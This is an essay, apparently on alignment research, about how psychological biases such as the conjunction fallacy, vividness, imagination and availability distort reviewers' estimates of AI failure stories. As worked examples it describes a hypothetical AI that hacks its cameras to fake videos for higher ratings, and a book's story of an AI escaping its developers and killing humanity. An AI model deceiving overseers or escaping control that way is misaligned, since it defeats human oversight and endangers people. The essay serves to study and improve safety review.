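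Gigerenzer answered that people who see only one version cannot contradict themselves. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to saying that a drug trial cannot show which of two drugs works better because no patient took both. Collins sides with Kahneman and Tversky, and their point seems more important for reviewing failure stories, because a reviewer who reads a single detailed story has no plainer version to compare it with. Gigerenzer's doubt that probability applies to single events is harder to dismiss, since nobody has failure rates for such AI systems. But a reviewer who accepts that doubt has to give up the probability standard altogether, and can't use the doubt to defend a high estimate for a detailed story.

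### Naming a cause that others had missed

Perhaps the most interesting objection is that mentioning Poland gave some forecasters a useful hint. Forecasters who read only about a break in relations had to think of possible causes themselves. If few of them thought of Poland, they may have underestimated the chance of a break, and those who read about the invasion may have been closer to the truth. Similarly, someone may doubt that a crossword clue has a sensible answer until a friend suggests the right word. The suggestion adds no new fact about the world, but it supplies an answer the person hadn't thought of.

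Tversky and Kahneman similarly describe the earthquake as a reminder of how the flood could happen. The averages are inconsistent whatever the explanation, but they do not show whether the estimate for the break alone was too low, the estimate for the invasion and the break was too high, or both. A third group of forecasters, reminded of Poland but asked only about the break, would have helped to separate these possibilities, but the study did not have one.

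The hint does not explain the other experiments as easily. Students who compared the two statements about Mr. F. saw his possible age and his possible heart attack together, so they could use the reminder for both judgements, yet more than half still made the error. A named cause probably both brings a neglected possibility to mind, which can improve an estimate, and makes the particular version seem more probable than it should.

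Suppose a reviewer gives a 5 percent chance that a system will end up hacking its cameras, then reads the video-rating story and gives that story a 15 percent chance. One of the numbers has to change. If the story revealed a route the reviewer had never considered, the 5 percent was probably too low. If the reviewer already knew about the route and was only impressed by how well the steps fitted together, the 15 percent is probably too high.

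Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and for establishing that an outcome is feasible, which is roughly how ARC's breaker uses them, but they warned against relying on scenarios as the main way to estimate probability. A lawyer who guesses at a motive can make a case more coherent and convincing, although each guess is one more thing that could be false. They also warned that scenarios favour outcomes reached by a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over equally probable outcomes that could come about in many ways, each of them unlikely. A builder who explains step by step why training will produce an honest system can therefore benefit from this error, just as a breaker can.

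### What recent replications found

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated a study that Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, had designed together. The two ran its three experiments in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig suspected that people take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone who belongs to either group. He expected the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the conjunction bias because it is harder to read that way.

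The replication had 1,032 participants recruited online, and the researchers registered their plans before collecting data. Each participant saw one description and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda it fit. The average was 9.9 for "bank tellers", 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists". Adding feminism roughly doubled the estimate, and the clearer wording made no real difference. Asking for counts therefore did not prevent the effect when each person saw only one description.

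The same participants read about James, who grew up in a Bohemian family, dropped out of college and travelled to Asia to learn crafts. They showed no conjunction effect, estimating that 18.4 of 100 people like James were Republicans and 15.2 were both Republicans and artists. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the result as mixed.

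Payments and consultation also affect how often people make the error. Charness, Karni and Levin reran the Linda problem with small payments for correct answers, and let some participants consult one or two others. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that significantly fewer people made the error with payments than in the original study, and that the error rate fell sharply when people could consult, especially in groups of three. It concludes that the error may matter little for real economic decisions. That may be too optimistic for failure stories, because the participants could compare the two statements directly, and the problem had a correct answer that someone in the group could point out.

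The results for Linda and James make it hard to predict how much any particular detail will mislead a reviewer. Of the 1983 experiments, the forecasting questions are the closest to failure stories, but there seems to be no registered replication of them. The error is real and can be large, but it would be wrong to assume that added detail has tripled the apparent probability of every story.

### Counting projects

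Tversky and Kahneman reduced the error most with the health survey. They asked one group of students what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and then what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. They changed the question for other groups of students, none of whom had studied statistics.

| How students answered | Share who made the error |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
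| As percentages, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| As counts out of 100 men | 25% |
| As counts out of 100 men, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman think counts help because they lead people to picture individual men, which makes it easy to see that the men over 55 who have had heart attacks are among all the men who have had them. A course in statistics also seemed to help, since only 28 percent of a group of advanced Stanford students who had taken one made the error with the original percentages.

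The error was harder to correct in the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments. The first was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the second was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The second argument convinced 65 percent of the students. People seem to find it easier to apply the rule to groups they can count than to the traits of one person. Failure stories usually describe the traits of a single AI system, so rewriting them as stories about many projects may help.

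Suppose 100 projects each follow the video-rating proposal with a very capable AI system. The probabilities below are invented, and each is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step in the story | Probability given the earlier steps | Projects remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The predicting network understands reality better than the raters | 0.8 | 80 |
| Some available plans gain influence that the raters can't see | 0.6 | 48 |
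| That influence is enough to hack the cameras and stage a convincing fiction | 0.5 | 24 |
| The search settles on a plan that does this | 0.5 | 12 |

No step looks unlikely, but the whole story happens in only 12 of the 100 projects. A reviewer who thinks mainly about the last step might estimate about a 50 percent chance that a system able to stage a perfect fiction would do so, then use that figure for the whole story. That estimate would be more than four times too high. Counting projects makes the mistake easier to notice, because the last step applies to only 24 of them.

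Counting also helps people avoid dismissing a general story because one version of it is improbable. If the general story happens in 12 projects, and the system enlists an outside attacker by email in a quarter of them, that version happens in only 3, but the general story still happens in all 12.

The figure of 12 depends on the guesses. A reviewer who put every step at 0.9 would get about 66 projects, and multiplying many guessed numbers adds further error. The proposal's chance of failure may also be higher than 12 percent, because some of the other 88 projects could go wrong in ways this story doesn't describe. The count only keeps the reviewer from giving a story a higher probability than one of its parts.

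Estimating the parts first is just as easy to apply here. Before reading a failure story, a reviewer can write down how likely the system is to hack its cameras for any reason, then compare that number with their estimate for the story. An organisation with several reviewers could also give some the bare outcome and others the full story, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the forecasters. If those who read the full story give higher numbers, the details have affected some reviewers' judgement, for better or worse.

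Reviewers can also ask what reason there is to believe each detail. The breaker may have a reason to think the system would change a configuration file, or may have chosen the file only as an example. If it is only an example, the reviewer can leave it out of the estimate and judge the claim it illustrates. This takes little effort, and it works even when the reviewer sees only one version of the story.

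### Conjunction errors in language models

Researchers now use language models to help review research, so it matters whether the models make conjunction errors too. The Linda problem alone is a poor test because it has appeared in so many books and articles that a model may have learned the answer without being able to apply the rule elsewhere.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses a version of the Linda problem with a different answer. The description states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the choice is whether she is a bank teller or is active in the feminist movement. The second option is certain, so answering requires no knowledge of conjunctions. The paper presents the solution from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as an example of "reasoning delirium".

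*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares how well LLMs solve classic probability puzzles and disguised versions of them. Many models did worse on the disguised versions, and those that answered without first working through the problem in writing did worst. The comparison may understate the difference, because some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzles despite the changes.

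Jev, a model built to make fast decisions, chooses from a list of options and gives a probability for each instead of writing out an answer. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the original conjunction problem 500 times, and it was right every time. They then gave it an adapted version, which again asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev was wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95 percent.

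Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more scenarios, which varied in subject, wording and language. Jev was wrong in 54 percent of 15,000 responses. It answered eleven scenarios correctly every time and nine incorrectly every time. In two others, its accuracy was either 0 or 100 percent, depending on which option came first. A reviewer who tested Jev on only one or two problems could therefore have reached almost any conclusion about its accuracy.

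General-purpose models have done much better. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models from Google, Mistral and Anthropic on 50 conjunction items and found error rates between 0 and 10 percent. The items differed from Jev's, so the figures are not directly comparable. In 27 to 47 percent of cases, the same five models broke a different rule, that a probability should keep moving in one direction as evidence for that direction builds up. That could be a serious weakness in judging failure stories, where a breaker often adds evidence one step at a time.

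Cho and Koshiyama also added one sentence of background to scenarios they gave to two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A favourable sentence raised the estimated chance of success by 13 to 15 percentage points, and an unfavourable one lowered it by 7 to 10 points. One favourable sentence said that the founder of a new company had ten years of experience in the industry. Some change is reasonable, because a founder's experience is evidence about whether a company will succeed. In the conjunction error, however, the added detail is part of what the model has to predict. A failure story often mixes facts about the system with guesses about what it will do, and a model might treat the guesses as facts.

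Language models also show some sign of relying on something like resemblance. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) finds that models become unreliable at telling possible events from impossible ones when the possible events are atypical and the words in the sentence give no clue. The study did not test conjunctions, but the same weakness might lead models to underrate unusual failure stories and overrate familiar ones.

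To get a model's estimate for a failure story, a researcher could ask about the bare outcome and the full story in separate conversations, changing the wording and the order of the options each time. If the full story gets a higher probability, the researcher should ask the model why and check whether the story revealed a new route to failure or only described a familiar one more convincingly.

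## Judging a story that is vivid, strange or one's own

Two breakers could tell the video-rating story with the same four steps. One might write a dry list, and the other might begin with a night-shift technician who sees a quiet street on her monitor while machines tear up the real street outside. The technician adds nothing to the case against the proposal, so readers should not judge the failure more likely because of her.

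Psychologists have studied several reasons why she might. The second version uses more vivid language, and it may also be easier to imagine or more absorbing to read. Both breakers also had to explain how the failure comes about, which can change their opinion of it. The evidence is better for the effects of imagining and explaining than for the effect of vivid wording, though people often lump all these influences together as "vividness".

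### Imagining an outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming American presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance of victory than those who imagined Ford winning did.

In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season. But imagining made no difference to their predictions of the team's record for the season. Perhaps a record is easier to estimate from past results, so imagination had less influence.

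Carroll explained the effect by availability, since an outcome someone has just imagined comes to mind more easily. If that is right, an outcome that people struggle to imagine should seem less likely after they try. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, reprinted from 1985) by telling students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students were told about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the illness, while imagining the hard-to-picture ones made them think it less likely.

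People also seem to draw conclusions from how hard it is to remember things. In a 1991 experiment, people who recalled six occasions on which they had been assertive rated themselves as more assertive than people who recalled twelve. The second group had recalled more evidence but had found it harder to do so.

Failure stories, like the headache and the inflamed liver, differ in how easy they are to imagine. A hacked camera is easy to picture, but the failure Christiano described for imitative generalization is much harder. In that failure, people adopt a model of the world whose concepts are too alien for them to find the diamond in it. A reviewer who can't imagine this failure may mistake that difficulty for evidence that it is improbable.

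Lack of experience can have the same effect. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in the early 1960s. Kates thought they had trouble imagining floods that had never occurred, and didn't worry about losses greater than those from floods they remembered. Nobody has experienced a takeover by an AI system, so reviewers could easily make the same mistake.

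Slovic and colleagues also warn that discussing a remote hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence indicates. Their example is recombinant DNA research, in which biologists combine genetic material from different organisms. Leading researchers told the public about a remote risk that new organisms might cause contamination, and soon regretted it. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, scarier scenarios got more publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. This fits the experiments on imagination but is weaker evidence, because nobody measured how likely people thought an accident was before and after the publicity.

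### Explaining an outcome

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which Lee Ross and colleagues gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients. The participants explained in writing why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Participants knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it made them think the patient was more likely to have done it.

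Hirt and Markman measured the size of this effect among 115 people interested in baseball. Early in the 1993 season, the participants read reports on the seven teams in one division. Some then imagined that the Montreal Expos had finished first and wrote down possible explanations. On average, they gave the Expos a 69 percent chance of finishing first, compared with 46 percent among people who explained nothing, though both groups had read the same reports. Among those who explained only the Expos' win, people who knew more about baseball gave the team a lower chance, which suggests that expertise reduces the effect somewhat.

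Explaining an outcome may raise people's confidence in it mainly because it makes them imagine it. In both of Carroll's experiments, students who explained the outcome as well as imagining it gave much the same answers as students who only imagined it. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) attributes both effects to the same process. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it would account for what they know. While doing this, they look for evidence that fits, interpret unclear evidence in its favour, and neglect the alternatives. Koehler concludes that any task requiring people to treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

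Searching for failure stories is a task of this kind, because Christiano begins by assuming that the algorithm fails. This is a sensible way to find out whether a failure is possible, but Koehler's account suggests it will also make the failure seem more probable. The effect may last. Hirt and Markman mention a study in which people remained more confident in a theory about other people's behaviour a week after explaining it.

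Builders face the same problem when they explain why a proposal will succeed. In a 1981 study by Steven Sherman and colleagues, people who explained why they might succeed at an upcoming anagram task came to expect that they would. A builder who spends months working out why training should produce an honest reporter is likely to become more confident that it will, even if the arguments have not improved.

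The evidence is mixed on whether people trust their own stories too much and should leave the judging to others. One experiment suggested that onlookers judge how likely a decision is to be right more accurately than the person who made it, perhaps because they have more attention to spare. But Koehler found in 1994 that people who came up with their own hypotheses before making a prediction considered more alternatives, and were less overconfident, than people who evaluated someone else's hypotheses.

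These findings may be compatible. In most of the explanation experiments, participants only had to explain an outcome the psychologists had chosen, so they had no reason to think of another. A breaker who begins by assuming failure is more like the baseball fans who explained a win by the Expos, while one who considers several ways for a proposal to turn out, including success, is more like the people in Koehler's 1994 experiment. Whether the breaker seriously considered other outcomes may matter more than whether the story is the breaker's own.

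### Vivid wording

In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence on whether vivid information is more persuasive than dull information, and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Many people expect a stronger effect, and psychologists once largely did too. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, report that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, and can make them more or less favourable. They suggest that its effect depends on which thoughts come to mind and whether those thoughts support the message. For instance, a description of machines tearing up a street might remind one reviewer of a real accident and another of a bad film.

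Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. The experiments compared vivid messages, such as photographs or personal stories, with duller ones, such as scientific diagrams or statistics. On average, vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread) and intentions by 0.39. An effect of 0.31 means that the average person who saw the vivid message was more favourable than about 62 percent of the people who saw the dull one, compared with 50 percent if vividness had no effect.

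This is a modest effect, and individual results vary widely. The effect on attitudes was 1.52 standard deviations in an experiment with 53 passers-by and practically zero in another with 142 students. The true average may be smaller than 0.31, because Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without the figures behind it.

The experiments also measured attitudes and intentions, such as how much people liked a product or whether they intended to stop smoking, whereas a reviewer has to judge how likely a failure is. Someone can come to dislike the idea of an AI system that fakes its videos without thinking it more likely to happen. The 2016 analysis makes it hard to argue that vividness never matters, but it does not show that vivid wording leads people to give a failure a higher probability.

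Blondé and Girandola also describe two experiments in which people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a dull one, although it did not change their attitudes any more. Someone who complains that a failure story convinces people only because it is dramatic may therefore be overestimating how much the drama sways other readers.

### Becoming absorbed in a story

Readers sometimes become so involved in a story that they stop noticing their surroundings. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) calls this transportation and measures it with a questionnaire. Readers rated statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", and others about how clearly they could picture the characters. A story doesn't need colourful language to be absorbing, and such language can also appear in descriptions that tell no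 story.

In three of their four experiments, Green and Brock used a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to the ones the story implied. Absorption may have changed their minds, or people who already held such beliefs may have been more easily absorbed. The fourth experiment, with 258 participants and a different story, helps to separate these explanations. Green and Brock gave readers different instructions on how to read, and when the instructions made readers less absorbed, their beliefs were also less in line with the story.

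In another of the experiments, sixty-nine people looked for false notes in the story about the mall, and those who were highly absorbed found fewer. Green and Brock suggest that absorbed readers are less willing or less able to disbelieve what they read, and that facts contradicting the story come to mind less easily. A reviewer who applies the consistency standard is looking for such facts, so an absorbing failure story may survive review because the reviewer overlooks a contradiction, even if the reviewer never estimates a probability.

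Knowing the subject may not prevent this. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a 2004 study by Melanie Green, 152 students read about a gay man attending a reunion of his college fraternity. The more absorbed they were, the more realistic they found the story. Those who already knew something about its themes tended to be more absorbed. If the same is true of failure stories, alignment researchers may find them unusually absorbing, although they also know more facts that could expose a contradiction.

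As a simple precaution, the breaker can give the reviewer both the story and a separate, bare list of the claims it depends on. The reviewer can then look for contradictions in the list, which is less likely than the story to absorb them.

### Stories that resemble science fiction

In a 2002 paper on risks to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "good-story bias". Much of what people hear about the future comes from films and novels, so the scenarios that make good entertainment may seem the most realistic. Bostrom observed that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning. He thought this would be less fun to watch than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots, but might be much more probable.

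To correct for the good-story bias, Bostrom suggested giving dramatic possibilities less probability and dull ones more. He added that this might raise the estimate of total risk, because people may have ignored dull ways for humanity to die out. When people review alignment proposals, the bias would make them overestimate the probability of a story in which the AI system hates its makers, and underestimate that of one in which companies gradually hand over decisions to systems nobody understands.

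In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that people should not use films such as *The Terminator* even as a starting point for discussion. Screenwriters choose events because they make a good plot, which doesn't make them likely. A discussion that begins with the film tends to stay close to it, so people argue about whether AI systems will rebel and never consider possibilities that no film has shown.

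But resemblance to fiction can also lead people to dismiss a story. A reviewer may hear that an AI system escapes from its developers, recognise the plot of several films, and stop listening, suspecting that the breaker took the idea from those films and has no better reason for it. That suspicion is fair if the breaker offers only the plot, but not if the breaker gives a reason for each step, because the films don't affect whether those reasons are good. In the video-rating story, the system fakes videos because it is searching for the highest rating, and a reviewer can check that reasoning without reference to any film.

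Green and Brock's results suggest that readers don't automatically discount fiction. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to how absorbed people were or what they believed afterwards. However, their story was about a stabbing in a mall, which people know can happen. An AI takeover sounds like fiction and is outside anyone's experience, and Sherman and colleagues' results suggest that it might seem less likely after people try and fail to imagine it. A reader's reaction probably depends on whether the story is familiar enough to picture without seeming borrowed from fiction.

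### The takeover story in a 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building an AI system far more intelligent than people, using anything like present methods, would lead to human extinction. The middle part of the book is a failure story in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI system called Sable. Sable escapes its developers' control and gains more and more influence, partly through an engineered disease, and in the end everyone dies.

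Yudkowsky and Soares say that the details of their story are there to make an abstract argument concrete, and that the real course of events would be different. They think the outcome is much easier to predict than the route to it. Someone who plays chess against a top program can be confident of losing without knowing a single move the program will make.

On this view, the story of Sable is one detailed version of a general claim, much as the configuration file was one version of the camera story. Doubts about the engineered disease count only against that version, and evidence for the general claim has to come from elsewhere in the book.

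The chess comparison is helpful but limited. People can confidently predict that a strong chess program will beat a person because such programs have done so many thousands of times, and because everyone agrees that the program is playing to win. Applied to Sable, the comparison assumes two things that are in dispute, that training would produce a system that wants something incompatible with human survival and that developers would not notice in time.

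Readers also seem unlikely to keep the details separate from the conclusion. Participants in the explanation experiments knew that the events were hypothetical, and many of Green and Brock's readers knew that they were reading fiction, but this knowledge did little to protect their judgment. Labeling the story as an illustration is honest, but readers may still come away thinking that a takeover is more likely because they spent three chapters imagining one.

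Research on AI risk messages gives some idea of how large such effects might be. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more throughout. A headline is much shorter than a failure story, and readers can also infer from it that somebody considers the risk newsworthy, which is a kind of evidence. A better test would isolate the effect of storytelling by giving some people the story of Sable and others a plain list of the same events, then asking both groups how likely a takeover is.

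### Explaining the opposite outcome

If explaining one outcome makes it seem too likely, explaining another might correct the mistake. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this idea in 1984 and found that asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias in their judgements, while telling them to be unbiased did not. For example, people could ask themselves whether they would have rated a study just as highly if its results had pointed the other way.

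Hirt and Markman tried several versions of this remedy on their baseball fans. Some fans explained why the Expos might finish first, and then why another team might. The table shows how likely the fans then thought an Expos win was.

| What people explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| A win by the Expos | 69% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
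| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Cardinals and the Cubs were reasonable contenders. The Marlins were a new team in their first season, and almost everyone expected them to do badly. Explaining a win by the Marlins had no reliable effect, and people remained nearly as sure of the Expos as if they had explained nothing else. More generally, the less plausible people found a win by the second team, the higher the chance they gave the Expos.

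The remedy seems to work by reminding people that other outcomes are possible. People who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs moved up the Philadelphia Phillies, a strong team that nobody had asked them to consider, but ranked the team they had explained no higher than other people did. In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, about a game between two teams, even explaining two different margins of victory for the same side made people less biased. So a reviewer might benefit from working out a second version of the same failure, as well as a version in which the proposal succeeds.

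A breaker who has just written the four-step story about the video-rating proposal could write another in which the developers follow the proposal and nothing terrible happens. Perhaps the search is too weak to find plans that stage a convincing fiction, or every such plan requires preparations that the raters would notice. The second story has to be one the breaker can take seriously. A story in which the system turns out to be kind would be the breaker's equivalent of the Marlins, and might leave them as sure of failure as before. If the breaker can't think of anything better, the builder should supply the alternative, since the builder presumably has reasons to expect success.

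One or two good alternatives seem enough, and asking for a long list would probably be a mistake. People who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertiveness concluded that they were not very assertive, and a reviewer who struggles to write a twelfth success story might similarly decide that success is unlikely.

A more serious limitation is that the remedy returns people to what they thought before, which may have been wrong. In their first experiment, Hirt and Markman gave 307 students information about two firefighters that showed no relationship between taking risks and being good at the job. The students estimated the relationship as a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Those who explained why risk-takers would make better firefighters estimated 0.65 on average, and those who explained why they would make worse ones estimated −0.17. Students who explained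 two different relationships gave estimates of about 0.3, close to the 0.32 given by students who explained nothing. The second explanation removed the effect of the first, but the students still saw a relationship that was not in the data, presumably because they already believed that firefighters need to take risks.

Similarly, a reviewer who already had the wrong idea of how AI systems behave before reading a failure story will still have it after explaining the opposite outcome. Explaining that outcome can undo the effect of having worked on the story, but it can't provide the missing evidence about how likely the failure is.

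It also has little use under the consistency standard. A believable story in which the proposal succeeds does not show that the failure story contradicts anything, so the proposal still fails. A reviewer who applies this standard needs instead to explain how the failure story could contain a contradiction. Koehler's account suggests one way to do this, which is to assume for ten minutes that a colleague has already found the contradiction and try to work out where it was. This might make the reviewer too confident that a contradiction exists, but that error is easy to catch because the reviewer would have to point to the contradiction.

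## Searching for other stories: what comes to mind and what is missed

Ruling out one failure story does not show that a proposal will work, because it would still fail if any other story were true. Suppose the developers in the video-rating example invent cameras that nobody can hack. The four-step story no longer works, so the reviewer spends an afternoon trying to think of another and cannot. The reviewer then has to judge how much they have learned from the failed search.

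It depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Call the chance that it would have found a story, if there was one to find, d. If the reviewer started out thinking it equally likely that another story did or didn't exist, then after an empty search

P(another story exists) = (1 − d) / (2 − d).

The probability falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent when d is 90 percent, but only to about 41 percent when d is 30 percent.

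Reviewers rarely know d, so they are likely to rely on availability. A reviewer who can't think of another story may conclude that few remain, when the remaining ones are just hard to think of. The best evidence that people make this mistake comes from experiments in which psychologists removed causes from a list, so they knew exactly what was missing.

### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to judge the safety of complicated systems such as nuclear reactors. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a simpler one for a car that fails to start.

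Ninety-three students saw a tree with seven categories: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and a catch-all called "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each category caused. Another 29 students saw a shorter tree that left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Both groups read in their instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

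On the shorter tree, a broken ignition belongs in the catch-all. Students with the full tree had blamed the three omitted categories for 39.0 percent of failures and the catch-all for 7.8 percent, so students with the shorter tree should have given the catch-all about 46.8 percent, but they gave it only 14.0 percent. The experimenters repeated the test with 26 students whose tree instead left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, and with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

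| Who saw the shorter tree | Share due to the catch-all | Share they gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics gave the catch-all about half the share it should have had, but that figure slightly overstates how well they adjusted. Mechanics who saw the full tree had already given it 6.0 percent. Removing three categories should have added 38.1 percentage points, but it added 15.5, about 41 percent of the correct increase. By the same measure, the two groups of students made only 16 and 28 percent of the correct increase. Most of the rest went to the causes still listed. Among the students whose tree kept the battery, its share rose from 26 to 43 percent, though they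 had learned nothing new about batteries.

Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as everyone else. The mechanics appear slightly more sensitive than that in the figures, but only 13 of them saw the full tree and 16 the shorter one, so the difference may not mean much. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely.

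The experiment did not compare anyone's answers with real breakdowns. As with the forecasts about Poland, part of the gap could exist because people gave too much weight to the causes named on the full tree. The 46.8 percent is the figure needed for consistency, and the true figure may be lower.

More worryingly for reviewers, a follow-up study found that people who saw a shorter tree also thought starting failures of all kinds were less likely than people who saw the full tree did. If the same thing happens with alignment proposals, a reviewer who overlooks a whole class of failures will think the proposal safer than they otherwise would, as well as blaming the wrong causes.

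### Why the catch-all gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility.

According to the availability explanation, the words "ignition system" remind people of a worn spark plug but "all other problems" does not, and people can't give weight to a cause they haven't thought of.

Ambiguity means that the boundaries between categories are unclear. Someone who thinks of a faulty starter motor might count it under the battery, because the symptoms are similar. Edward Hirt, who later ran the baseball experiments with Markman, proposed an explanation of this kind with John Castellan in 1988. On this view, people think of the missing causes but count them under another heading. That could account for some of the battery's extra share, but it doesn't explain why people with a shorter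 tree also thought starting failures less likely overall.

The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. A low estimate for the catch-all category would then be sensible. Someone reading a developer's official list of risks might reason this way, though they may trust the developer too much. A reviewer who wrote the list alone isn't relying on anyone else's judgment, so availability seems the more serious problem for them.

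People may also start by dividing the probability equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little. This would help explain another of the car results, in which people blamed the same set of problems for about 30 percent more failures when the experimenters split one category into two. Support theory, a general account of how descriptions affect judged probability, grew partly out of findings like this one. A breaker who splits "hacks the cameras" into hacking by configuration file and hacking by email may therefore make it look more important without adding a new way to fail, while all the unnamed failures still share one catch-all category.

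### Dramatic causes and quiet ones

People overlook some kinds of causes more than others. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which of two causes of death was more common in the United States. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose strokes. Asthma killed over 900 times as many people as botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, yet the students' answers implied that the two were not far apart.

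People generally overestimated dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated less dramatic ones that kill one person at a time. Newspapers have a similar slant. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American papers, one on each coast. The papers ran more than three times as many articles about deaths from accidents as about deaths from disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many people. Even after the researchers allowed for how common each cause was, people most overestimated the causes that appeared most often in the papers. This doesn't prove that the papers misled anyone, because editors may print what readers already care about.

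*The availability heuristic and perceived risk* (Folkes, 1988) found in four studies that how easily consumers could recall examples influenced how likely they thought a product was to fail.

Hacked cameras come to mind easily for a reviewer of the video-rating proposal, as homicide does for people estimating causes of death. A less dramatic failure might begin with raters who see thousands of videos and gradually stop noticing a small, harmful side effect that appears in most of them. Nothing in that story would make the news, and AI incidents that recently did will come to mind sooner. Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to be enough to fix it. When Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants about these biases and asked them to avoid them, the participants' estimates did not improve.

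### When a long search feels hard

If a reviewer thinks of three failure stories in ten minutes, asking for twelve can mislead them, because the search gets harder as it goes on and people draw conclusions from how hard it feels. In one study, people who recalled twelve examples of their own assertiveness decided that they were not very assertive.

In another of those 1991 experiments, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues played music and suggested that it would affect how easily people remembered things. When people could attribute their difficulty remembering to the music, the pattern reversed, and those who recalled more examples rated themselves as more assertive. So the difficulty seems to affect people's judgments because they treat it as evidence.

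In 2018, Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson combined 263 studies in which people listed either a few examples of something or many. They found a medium-sized effect on average, but estimated that selective publication of positive results might account for up to a third of it. In standard studies, the feeling of ease explained between a third and a half of the effect. The effect is probably real but smaller than the published results suggest, and something besides ease contributes to it.

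*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* combines this work with the fault trees. People who had to give only a few reasons for a failure assigned a larger share to the catch-all than people who had to give many. The second group found the task harder and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the catch-all didn't contain much. Asking people to list twelve failure stories could therefore improve the list but make their estimate of what it leaves out less accurate.

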